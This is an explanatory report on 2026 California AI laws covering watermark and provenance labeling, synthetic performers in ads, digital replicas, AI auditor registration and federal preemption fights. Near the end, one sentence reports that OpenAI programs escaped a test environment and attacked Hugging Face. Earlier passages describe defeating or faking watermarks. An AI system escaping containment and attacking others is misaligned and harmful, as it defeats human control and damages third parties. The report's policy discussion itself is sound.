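Other watermarks are much weaker. *SAMP* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that accuracy for the academic watermark Tree-Ring fell from 98 percent on unaltered images to 87 percent after JPEG compression and to 6 percent after cropping. The best systems are more durable than the Assembly committee suggested when it wrote that common screenshot tools remove watermarks relatively easily, although a determined attacker may still defeat them.

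People can also fake a watermark. The committee describes someone feeding a real photograph into an AI system that adds the mark but changes nothing else, which makes genuine evidence look AI-generated.

### What SB 1000 changes

The table compares the original rules with the enacted text of SB 1000 from CalMatters (2026).

| | Rules from August 2, 2026 | Rules from September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
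| Companies covered | More than one million monthly visitors or users | Any size, if the system is open to the public in California |
| Visible label | Company must offer it | No duty to offer it |
| Checking tool | Company's own | Company's own or a suitable outside tool |
| Hidden label | Company, system, time and identifier | Also whether the system created or altered the content |
| Licensee that disables labels | Company must revoke the license | Company must end the license or demand a fix within 72 hours of finding out |
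| Entertainment exemption | Video games, television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" | Video games only |

A picture doesn't need a label if AI was used only to crop, resize or brighten it. The hidden label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. Since current methods often fail, companies and prosecutors may disagree about what is feasible.

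Becker argued that visible labels mislead people by implying that everything without one is authentic. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that support this concern, in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wanted to keep the option of visible labels because they are the quickest way for people to learn where content came from.

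SB 1000 doesn't entirely avoid the problem Becker described, because platforms will soon show visible notices based on the hidden labels. The bill mainly affects pictures people see elsewhere, such as in an email or a text message. Companies can still add visible marks voluntarily. Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large company or a hobbyist who left an image generator online without hidden labels for 30 days could owe $150,000. Small developers can reduce their costs by using an outside checking tool, but the law doesn't reduce their penalties.

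Until 2029, SB 1000 also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had warned that someone with ALS who speaks through an AI voice could have their own words labeled as synthetic, and that the label might also reveal their disability. A company that falsely claims to offer such a system faces a penalty of $50,000 a day.

### Why SB 1000 took effect at once

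Becker wanted to correct the original Act before companies had to start following it on August 2, so lawmakers made SB 1000 an urgency bill. Urgency bills take effect as soon as the governor signs them but need a two-thirds vote, which is 27 votes in the Senate (Senate Rules Committee, *SB 1000*, 2026). The Senate passed an earlier version 33 to 1.

The bill still missed the date by almost two months, so lawmakers ended any penalty lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows. For example, a company that offered no visible label in August can't lose such a case now.

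The official reasons for urgency included fraud, public health and election integrity. Midterm elections were five weeks away, but the law could do little for them because platforms didn't have to display the labels until January.

### What AB 2713 requires of platforms

AB 2713 applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), from January 1 a platform must:

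- check whether content has provenance data;
- show clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a device such as a camera;
- name the AI system or device, if applicable;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it.

As far as technically feasible, a platform also must not knowingly strip this data from content that people upload, share or download. A company that knows its compression software deletes manifests would struggle to call the loss accidental, especially if it could copy the manifests to the compressed file.

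Most of these duties come from the 2025 amendment. The California Legislature's *AB 2713*, a floor analysis, explains that the new bill lets platforms offer provenance data for download without the picture and extends the ban on stripping that data to downloads. To hinder forgers, the downloaded data must be in a format that is hard to attach to an unrelated picture.

Platforms can ignore data that neither follows nor works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. That may include a company's private watermark, even if it is the only label left after a screenshot.

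### An example: one picture's route to a feed

Suppose that in February 2027 someone uses a small company's AI system to make a realistic picture of a flooded street in Sacramento.

1. **Generator.** The company adds a signed manifest and perhaps an invisible watermark. Before SB 1000, it had no such duty because it had too few users.
2. **Editing.** The user brightens the picture in an ordinary photo editor. An editor that supports C2PA adds the change to the record, but another might delete the record. The Act doesn't require the user to preserve it.
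3. **Upload.** If the manifest survives, the social media platform must detect it and, where feasible, keep it.
4. **Feed.** The platform displays a notice that AI made the picture and names the system. Anyone can inspect the details.
5. **Download.** A friend saves the picture from the platform, which may not knowingly strip the manifest from the download.
6. **Screenshot.** Another friend posts a screenshot on a second platform. The manifest is gone, and that platform may have nothing it is required to read.

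A suspicious viewer could still upload the screenshot to a checking tool, which might find the watermark. But each company's tool only has to identify that company's content, so the viewer would first have to guess which of many companies made the picture.

### How often do labels work?

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025. It repeated the test in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues later tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with files from ten AI tools. All the files carried standard signals.

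| Test | Material posted | Share that platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts | 33 percent overall; 55 percent on Pinterest, the best platform |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 67 percent on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50 percent on YouTube, about a third on TikTok and 14 percent on Instagram |
| September 2026 | Files from ten AI tools | 61 percent overall |

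Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two tests, which suggests real progress. The third test used different tools and platforms, so its higher figure doesn't measure further improvement.

Controlled tests may also make labels look more effective than they are in daily use. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts identify deepfakes among actual posts on sensitive subjects and found that platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some probably lost their labels before upload or came from tools that add none, and AB 2713 can't help with those.

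The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep the data by posting a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its manifest intact, to eight of them. None kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was AI-made, according to a copy of the Post's report in the AI Incident Database.

Some failures happen because companies record the same fact in different places. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed because Meta had used a different metadata field from the one those platforms check. SB 1000 should reduce such failures by requiring hidden labels to follow widely recognized standards or be compatible with them.

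The checking tools had problems too. After the Act took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies above the original threshold. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized all the images from the company's own system. The 13 included some of the largest companies in the industry, so the state may have trouble getting thousands of smaller ones to comply.

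### SB 1050: invented performers in advertisements

A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure or voice that looks or sounds realistically human but isn't recognizable as any particular person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" created in 2025 that has appeared in several advertisements.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) requires a clear disclosure if a synthetic performer appears prominently, which includes demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the narration or sales message, and reacting to it. The wording must be close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted." An AI-made crowd in the background doesn't need a disclosure unless it does one of these things.

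Two kinds of advertisement are exempt:

- those for films, games and other expressive works, if they use the performer in a way consistent with the work;
- those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words or provide accessibility features.

The duty falls on whoever creates the advertisement and has it published, which could include both a brand and its agency. A television station or website doesn't have to act until it receives a court order against the advertisement, which it must then remove as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible.

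A violation counts as false advertising, which is a misdemeanor. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Customers who lost money can sue for a refund or a court order, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected prosecutors to bring almost all the cases (*SB 1050*, 2026).

New York's law is broader. It generally requires disclosure whenever an advertiser knowingly uses a synthetic performer, according to Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next*.

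### SB 1111: AI copies of real people

California has long let people sue a business that knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. SB 1111 states that a likeness or voice includes a digital replica. The 2025 law SB 683 may already have had this effect, according to Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025). The digest of SB 1111 also calls the change a clarification, so someone whose replica appeared in an advertisement before 2027 may still have a claim.

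The person can recover the greater of their actual losses or $750, plus the profits from the unauthorized use. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) also allows punitive damages and requires the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. If a court temporarily orders the material removed, the business normally has two business days to comply.

People don't need to consent to uses in news, public affairs or sports coverage, or in political campaigns. Newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media aren't liable unless they knew the use was unauthorized.

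SB 1111 also removes a protection for employers whose advertisements incidentally show their staff. The law used to presume that an employer who failed to get consent had not knowingly misused the employee's picture. The change affects ordinary photographs too, so a company that puts its staff in a brochure should ask them first.

The bill's criminal part applies existing impersonation laws to digital replicas, so it could cover a scammer who copies a relative's voice to ask for money. Senator Angelique Ashby, the bill's author, emphasized victims of sexual deepfakes, and the criminal part may help some of them. The civil part helps them only if someone uses the image commercially, but a separate law already lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

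### Two advertisements for the same face cream

Suppose a company makes two video advertisements for a cream. In one, an AI copy of a famous living actor praises it. In the other, the speaker is an AI-generated woman who doesn't exist.

| | Copy of the actor | Invented woman |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 1111 | SB 1050 |
| What the company needs | The actor's consent | A clear disclosure |
| Is a disclosure enough? | No | Yes, if the advertisement is otherwise truthful |
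| Who can sue | The actor | Public prosecutors and, in limited cases, customers who lost money |
| Money at stake | At least $750, plus profits and possibly punitive damages | Up to $2,500 per violation, or refunds |

If the actor sues, they only have to prove how much revenue came from the unauthorized use. Suppose that was $200,000. The company must then prove its expenses, and if it can document $150,000, the actor can claim the remaining $50,000 as profits.

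The laws differ because they protect different people. An actor can lose their reputation and livelihood, but an AI-generated woman has neither, so SB 1050 protects the audience.

If the actor agrees to the copy, neither law requires the company to disclose that the actor never gave the performance. The actor's consent satisfies SB 1111, and SB 1050 doesn't apply because viewers can identify the actor. Ordinary advertising law still prohibits false claims about the cream. A related bill, SB 1146, would have required disclosure when a digital replica or synthetic performer played a health care provider in health advertisements, but it stalled in committee in August, according to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026).

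The company could also get into legal trouble if viewers readily identify its invented woman as a real actor. She is then a replica, and the company needs the actor's consent even if it discloses that AI made her.

### What performers, advertisers and developers wanted

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050 and supported SB 1111. It argued that people deserve to know who is selling to them, and that disclosure would give advertisers a clear choice about replacing human performers. The second argument is partly about jobs, since some companies may hire an actor to avoid the disclosure if customers dislike it.

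Four advertising associations opposed SB 1050. A coalition led by TechNet sought changes, warning that people would start to ignore disclosures if they appeared everywhere. It wanted the bill to require disclosure only when a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something important. It also asked for 30 days to correct mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties.

Lawmakers added the "prominently" test and the accessibility exception but not the deception test, the correction period or the cap. The compromise deals with most harmless background uses. But an advertiser may still need to disclose an AI-made hand that demonstrates a product, which the coalition had cited as a use that deceives no one.

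Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* proposed limiting the rule to advertisements that seem to show real customers. It pointed out that California doesn't require every advertisement to disclose that the people in it are actors. The comparison is fair about consumer deception, since an actor praising a cream may never have used it either, but the comparison doesn't address the union's concern about replacing performers.

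SB 1111 had broad support. Its sponsor was 11:11 Media, and the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN backed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it required a consumer warning, and Ashby left that requirement out of SB 1111.

No one had registered opposition to SB 1000 when the Assembly committee considered it in June. No association of small AI developers had taken a position, although small developers had the most to lose from ending the threshold. TechNet supported dropping visible labels. It also wanted an exemption for AI systems that companies supply to other businesses, but the final law doesn't include one.

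Free-speech organizations were also absent from the committee's lists for SB 1000 and SB 1050. Their usual objection to such laws is that the government shouldn't force people to speak. Lawmakers prepared for that argument by declaring that SB 1050 requires a "purely factual commercial disclosure", which courts often accept more readily than limits on political speech. The advertiser can still show the synthetic performer and make any claim about the product that advertising law allows.

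## Who will check AI systems, and who will check the auditors?

California will soon regulate AI auditors, although it still requires few companies to hire one. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, until January 1, 2028 to decide how a private body can become an independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses AI risks. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to join a public registry. Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026.

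### Why lawmakers wanted rules for auditors

Unlike certified public accountants, AI auditors need no license and have no common standard to follow. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

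The committee thought this helped explain why audit requirements kept failing. Lawmakers removed them from SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, and from SB 243 and SB 503. As of July 1, 2026, California still had no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system. The child-safety audits in SB 1119 came two months later.

Some of the best-known audits had no paying client. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether people will commit new crimes, and found that it rated Black people as riskier than white people even after accounting for factors such as prior crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favored white faces, which the company later confirmed. These cases show that outsiders can find serious faults, but they are weak evidence of how auditors behave when they are paid by the company they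 are checking.

### How an organization becomes an IVO

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish application requirements and criteria for choosing IVOs. It must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess an AI system's risks and identify the measurements and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages conflicts of interest;
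- is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on it for operations or management.

An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking into account problems such as misleading audit reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity. It must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

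SB 813 doesn't define "sufficient" expertise, so much depends on how strict the agency's criteria are. The bill also doesn't list the risks an IVO should assess or set an acceptable level of risk. One IVO might test whether a model helps hackers, while another might specialize in medical software.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to report what it found about any AI system, so lawmakers could learn how an IVO tests products without learning which ones did badly.

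The system is voluntary for AI companies. SB 813 explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing an AI system in California.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Under Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Developers could have used certification as a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

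The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrated the problem with the example of a company that notices serious safety faults in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The table follows that example through later versions of the bill.

| Version of SB 813 | Position of the pedestrian's family |
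|---|---|
| March 2025 | Can't hold the developer or the vehicle company liable without proving intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Can sue both, but the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care unless there is evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | Can sue both, with no presumption in the developer's favor |
| Enacted law | Can sue both; an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

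The May 2025 presumption described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) was already much weaker than the original defense. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the January version's provisions.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had argued that no shield was necessary because courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The final law comes close to that position. It treats the fact that an audit took place as relevant, whatever the result, so an audit could also hurt a developer. A family might use one to show that the developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

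Removing the shield changed who opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy opposed it in 2025, but by July 2026 all the registered opponents were business groups.

Lawmakers made another large change that summer by dropping a planned state commission. Under the June version of the bill, its seven members would have written two levels of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. Lawmakers instead told the agency to draw on existing standards, although GovBuddy's summary still describes a commission. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate gave final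 approval 37 to 0.

### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

To join the AI Auditor Registry, an auditor must give the agency its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires no exam or minimum qualification. The agency will publish this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement, and auditors must show their registration number in advertisements.

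Registered auditors must:

- follow widely recognized industry standards, where suitable ones exist;
- assign a team that has the necessary knowledge and skills;
- give the client a signed report on the results, the evidence for them and anything the auditor could not examine;
- keep the report and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

The report goes to the client. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, though another law might.

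An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such a relationship. An auditor also can't evaluate a system it helped design or operate. Someone who worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

The rule on moving in the other direction, from auditor to client, is weaker. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until their part in the audit ends. An earlier version of the rule would have banned them from taking such a job for another 12 months. Under the final law, an auditor who hopes to work for the client could audit it leniently and apply for a job the day after finishing.

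Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates alleged violations. This makes sense for conflicts of interest, which accountants have long had to manage, but an accounting license doesn't show that someone can test an AI model.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine. It also has no penalty for auditing without registration, so prosecutors would probably have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

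### Which audits need a registered auditor?

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The final definition also covers voluntary audits.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to recommend dismissals in 2029:

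- **Compliance check.** The warehouse hires a firm to check whether it follows SB 947's rules on human review. The firm must register, even though SB 947 doesn't require an audit.
- **Product comparison.** Before buying the software, the warehouse pays a consultant to compare its speed and price with a rival's. The consultant probably doesn't need to register, because this isn't an audit of legal compliance.
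- **Internal review.** The warehouse's own staff check whether managers follow SB 947. The ban covers any "person" who conducts a covered audit, but the registry is for auditors who work on behalf of someone else. Read literally, the staff could neither register nor do the review. A court would probably apply the ban only to outside auditors, since the state has no reason to stop companies from checking themselves.

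An IVO that does compliance audits will have to register as well. One that assesses only broader safety risks may not.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify organizations with expertise in AI risk | Regulate people who audit AI for compliance with state law |
| Must an auditor take part? | No | Yes, to do covered audits from 2029 |
| Must AI companies undergo an audit? | No | No |
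| Does the state assess expertise? | Yes, before designation | Not at registration |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Yes, a reasonable fee |
| Must anyone publish the findings? | No | No |
| Main sanction | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| Main deadline for the agency | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

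### Was California the first state or the third?

Two published descriptions of SB 813 are not quite right. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. The WilmerHale review on Mondaq calls California the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia.

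Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by November 1, 2026 on a possible IVO framework and, if it recommended one, to consider whether the state could license IVOs. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, celebrated Virginia's law as the first to advance the idea. That is accurate, but the law doesn't authorize anyone to verify AI systems.

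Connecticut went further with SB 5. An April analysis of the bill by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to check compliance with AI and data privacy laws. Governor Ned Lamont had signed SB 5 by May 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026), more than three months before Newsom signed the California bills.

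Connecticut therefore appears to have been the first to adopt state-approved AI verifiers, though on a trial basis. California arguably has the first permanent system and is the only one of the three known to ban unregistered auditors.

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 315, which would require developers of the largest AI models to have an independent audit every year if their revenue exceeds $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor had signaled that he would sign it.

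### The case for private auditors

Supporters argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write technical rules into statutes. Omidyar Network (2026) and others backed a model in which the state sets the goals and independent experts work out how to test for them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, added that safety tests mean little without minimum standards for who can credibly run them.

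Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the LEED rating system for green buildings. The accounting board and the institute are looser matches because they write standards but don't audit companies against them, and the final version of SB 813 dropped the commission that would have written standards for AI. LEED is closer because it certifies individual buildings, but a building changes much less after certification than an AI system does.

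Some developers want stronger rules than California's. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, covering four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

### The objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

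Lenient assessments are less of a danger now that they no longer protect a developer from lawsuits, and the ban on fees tied to results also helps. But a company can still choose its auditor and hire a different one next time, so an auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic's proposal deals with this more directly by suggesting government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It would also have evaluators publish their reviews.

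The shortage of expertise is harder to fix by law. AB 1405 provides much of the oversight that trade associations said was missing, but it can't supply audit standards, and its duty to follow industry standards has little force where none exist. The agency has more than a year to consult experts before its IVO criteria are due, which may help. TechNet would prefer that California rely on national and international standards, because Ohio was considering its own IVO plan and developers could face conflicting rules. SB 813 partly meets this request by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

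Critics also feared that companies would do just enough to pass. The Senate committee called this a "check-the-box" approach and doubted that any certification could anticipate every risk of a system that keeps changing. AB 1405 requires a statement of what the auditor couldn't examine, which should make a superficial audit easier to spot, at least for clients who read the statement.

The more serious weakness may be that few companies will volunteer for an assessment. TechNet complained in January 2026 that the framework lacked "clear incentives", and the final law offers a developer little beyond evidence it can use in court and perhaps customers' trust. Companies that expect a bad result have the least reason to request an assessment, and their products may be the ones that most need it.

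The committee analyses give no figures on how often paid AI auditors find or miss serious faults. SB 1119 could produce some of the first evidence in California, because the Attorney General will receive summaries of its audits. But the first audits are due on the day AB 1405's ban begins, so unregistered auditors may do many of them.

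## Can Washington or the courts stop these laws?

Congress could override many of the 22 laws but had not overridden any by early December 2026. President Trump can't override them by executive order, but his Justice Department can ask judges to strike down state AI laws. In April it joined a case against Colorado's AI law, but it doesn't appear to have sued over any of California's. The only known suits against the 22 laws are from Google, Meta and TikTok, which challenged AB 1709 mainly on First Amendment grounds.

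### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Without such a clause, a judge can still find a conflict if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives two examples of express preemption. Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act limits state rules on emissions from new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

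A president's order does not preempt state law because it directs federal agencies, not states. An agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power.

### Federal statutes that already apply

No existing federal statute seems likely to displace any of the 22 laws entirely, but several could displace parts of them:

- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data about children under 13 and overrides inconsistent state rules. The Ninth Circuit has allowed state-law claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids, but companies could argue that AB 2246 goes further and is therefore inconsistent.
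- The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits state rules on data sharing between affiliated companies. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit applied it against part of an earlier California financial privacy law, so SB 354's opt-out for affiliate sharing may be vulnerable. California could respond that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields state insurance laws from most federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance.
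- Federal law stops states from adding certain safety requirements for medical devices. This protection is strongest for devices that need full premarket approval. Most AI medical software reaches the market by an easier route, so much of SB 503 should survive.
- Federal labor law generally leaves disputes over union activity to the National Labor Relations Board. That could block SB 947's ban on predicting and punishing workers' use of their legal rights, where those rights concern unions.

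The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, are less of a threat because both generally let states protect people more strictly.

### The December 2025 order

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That November, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported, but that attempt also failed.

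The president signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. California had the most at stake, since it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told federal officials to:

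- create a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws;
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- deny the listed states some federal broadband money, and consider similar conditions on other grants;
- explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state laws that make AI systems alter "truthful outputs";
- draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

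The child-safety exception limits only the draft bill. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January. On April 24 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended unequal outcomes while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) noted that this appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

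Colorado replaced the law with a milder one on May 14, before any court had ruled. The suit may have pressured the state, but it set no precedent that the department could use against California.

Other parts of the order moved slowly. The list of onerous laws was still missing in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, because it would give the agency's view of the law and wouldn't bind judges, though a court could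 still find the FTC's reasoning persuasive.

### The bills in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome. It said states shouldn't regulate AI development or "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers.

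The main proposals differ greatly in what they would override:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would leave | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECURE Data Act | Any that "relates to" its privacy provisions | Existing federal privacy duties | House hearing in June |
| KIDS Act | Weaker protections for children online | Stricter protections | Passed the House on June 29 |
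| Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws specifically on AI development, for three years | Rules on using AI; general laws | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules for users of AI; protections for minors; general laws; state purchasing | One sponsor is rewriting it |

The SECURE Data Act would probably affect the new privacy laws most. It includes a right to delete data "obtained about" a person, so people would keep much of what SB 923 gave them, but they could lose DROP. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) describes a federal registry that would only link to data brokers' own websites and would cover only companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling data.

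The bill would also end some lawsuits under state wiretapping laws, according to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). It would go further than SB 690, which did not change wiretapping claims. But the bill is stricter than California's current law on sensitive data, because companies would need consent before processing it. Californians still lack that kind of opt-in rule after the veto of AB 1542.

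House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act without Democrats. A bipartisan privacy bill stalled in 2022 partly because California lawmakers opposed its preemption clause, according to Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026). A companion to the SECURE Data Act would revise the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and could affect SB 354.

The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117, but Senate sponsors of a rival bill declared it "dead" because it doesn't require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm, according to Mondaq's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Some senators were also discussing having Congress limit state AI laws in exchange for child-safety legislation, Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* reported.

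Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the two AI proposals. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt parts of SB 942, the AI Transparency Act that SB 1000 and AB 2713 amend (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act is narrower and covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which excludes most small AI companies.

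On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

### The White House accord and Newsom's response

On September 29, 2026, Trump announced an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. The text suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

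Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that it isn't legally enforceable. It therefore doesn't preempt any state law. It could bring more auditing work under California's rules, because from 2029 anyone whose audit also checks compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register under AB 1405.

Newsom had already begun planning further rules. In July, OpenAI programs had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 18, he gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend how to require outside safety evaluators, emergency "kill switches" and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had vetoed a 2024 bill with some of the same ideas.

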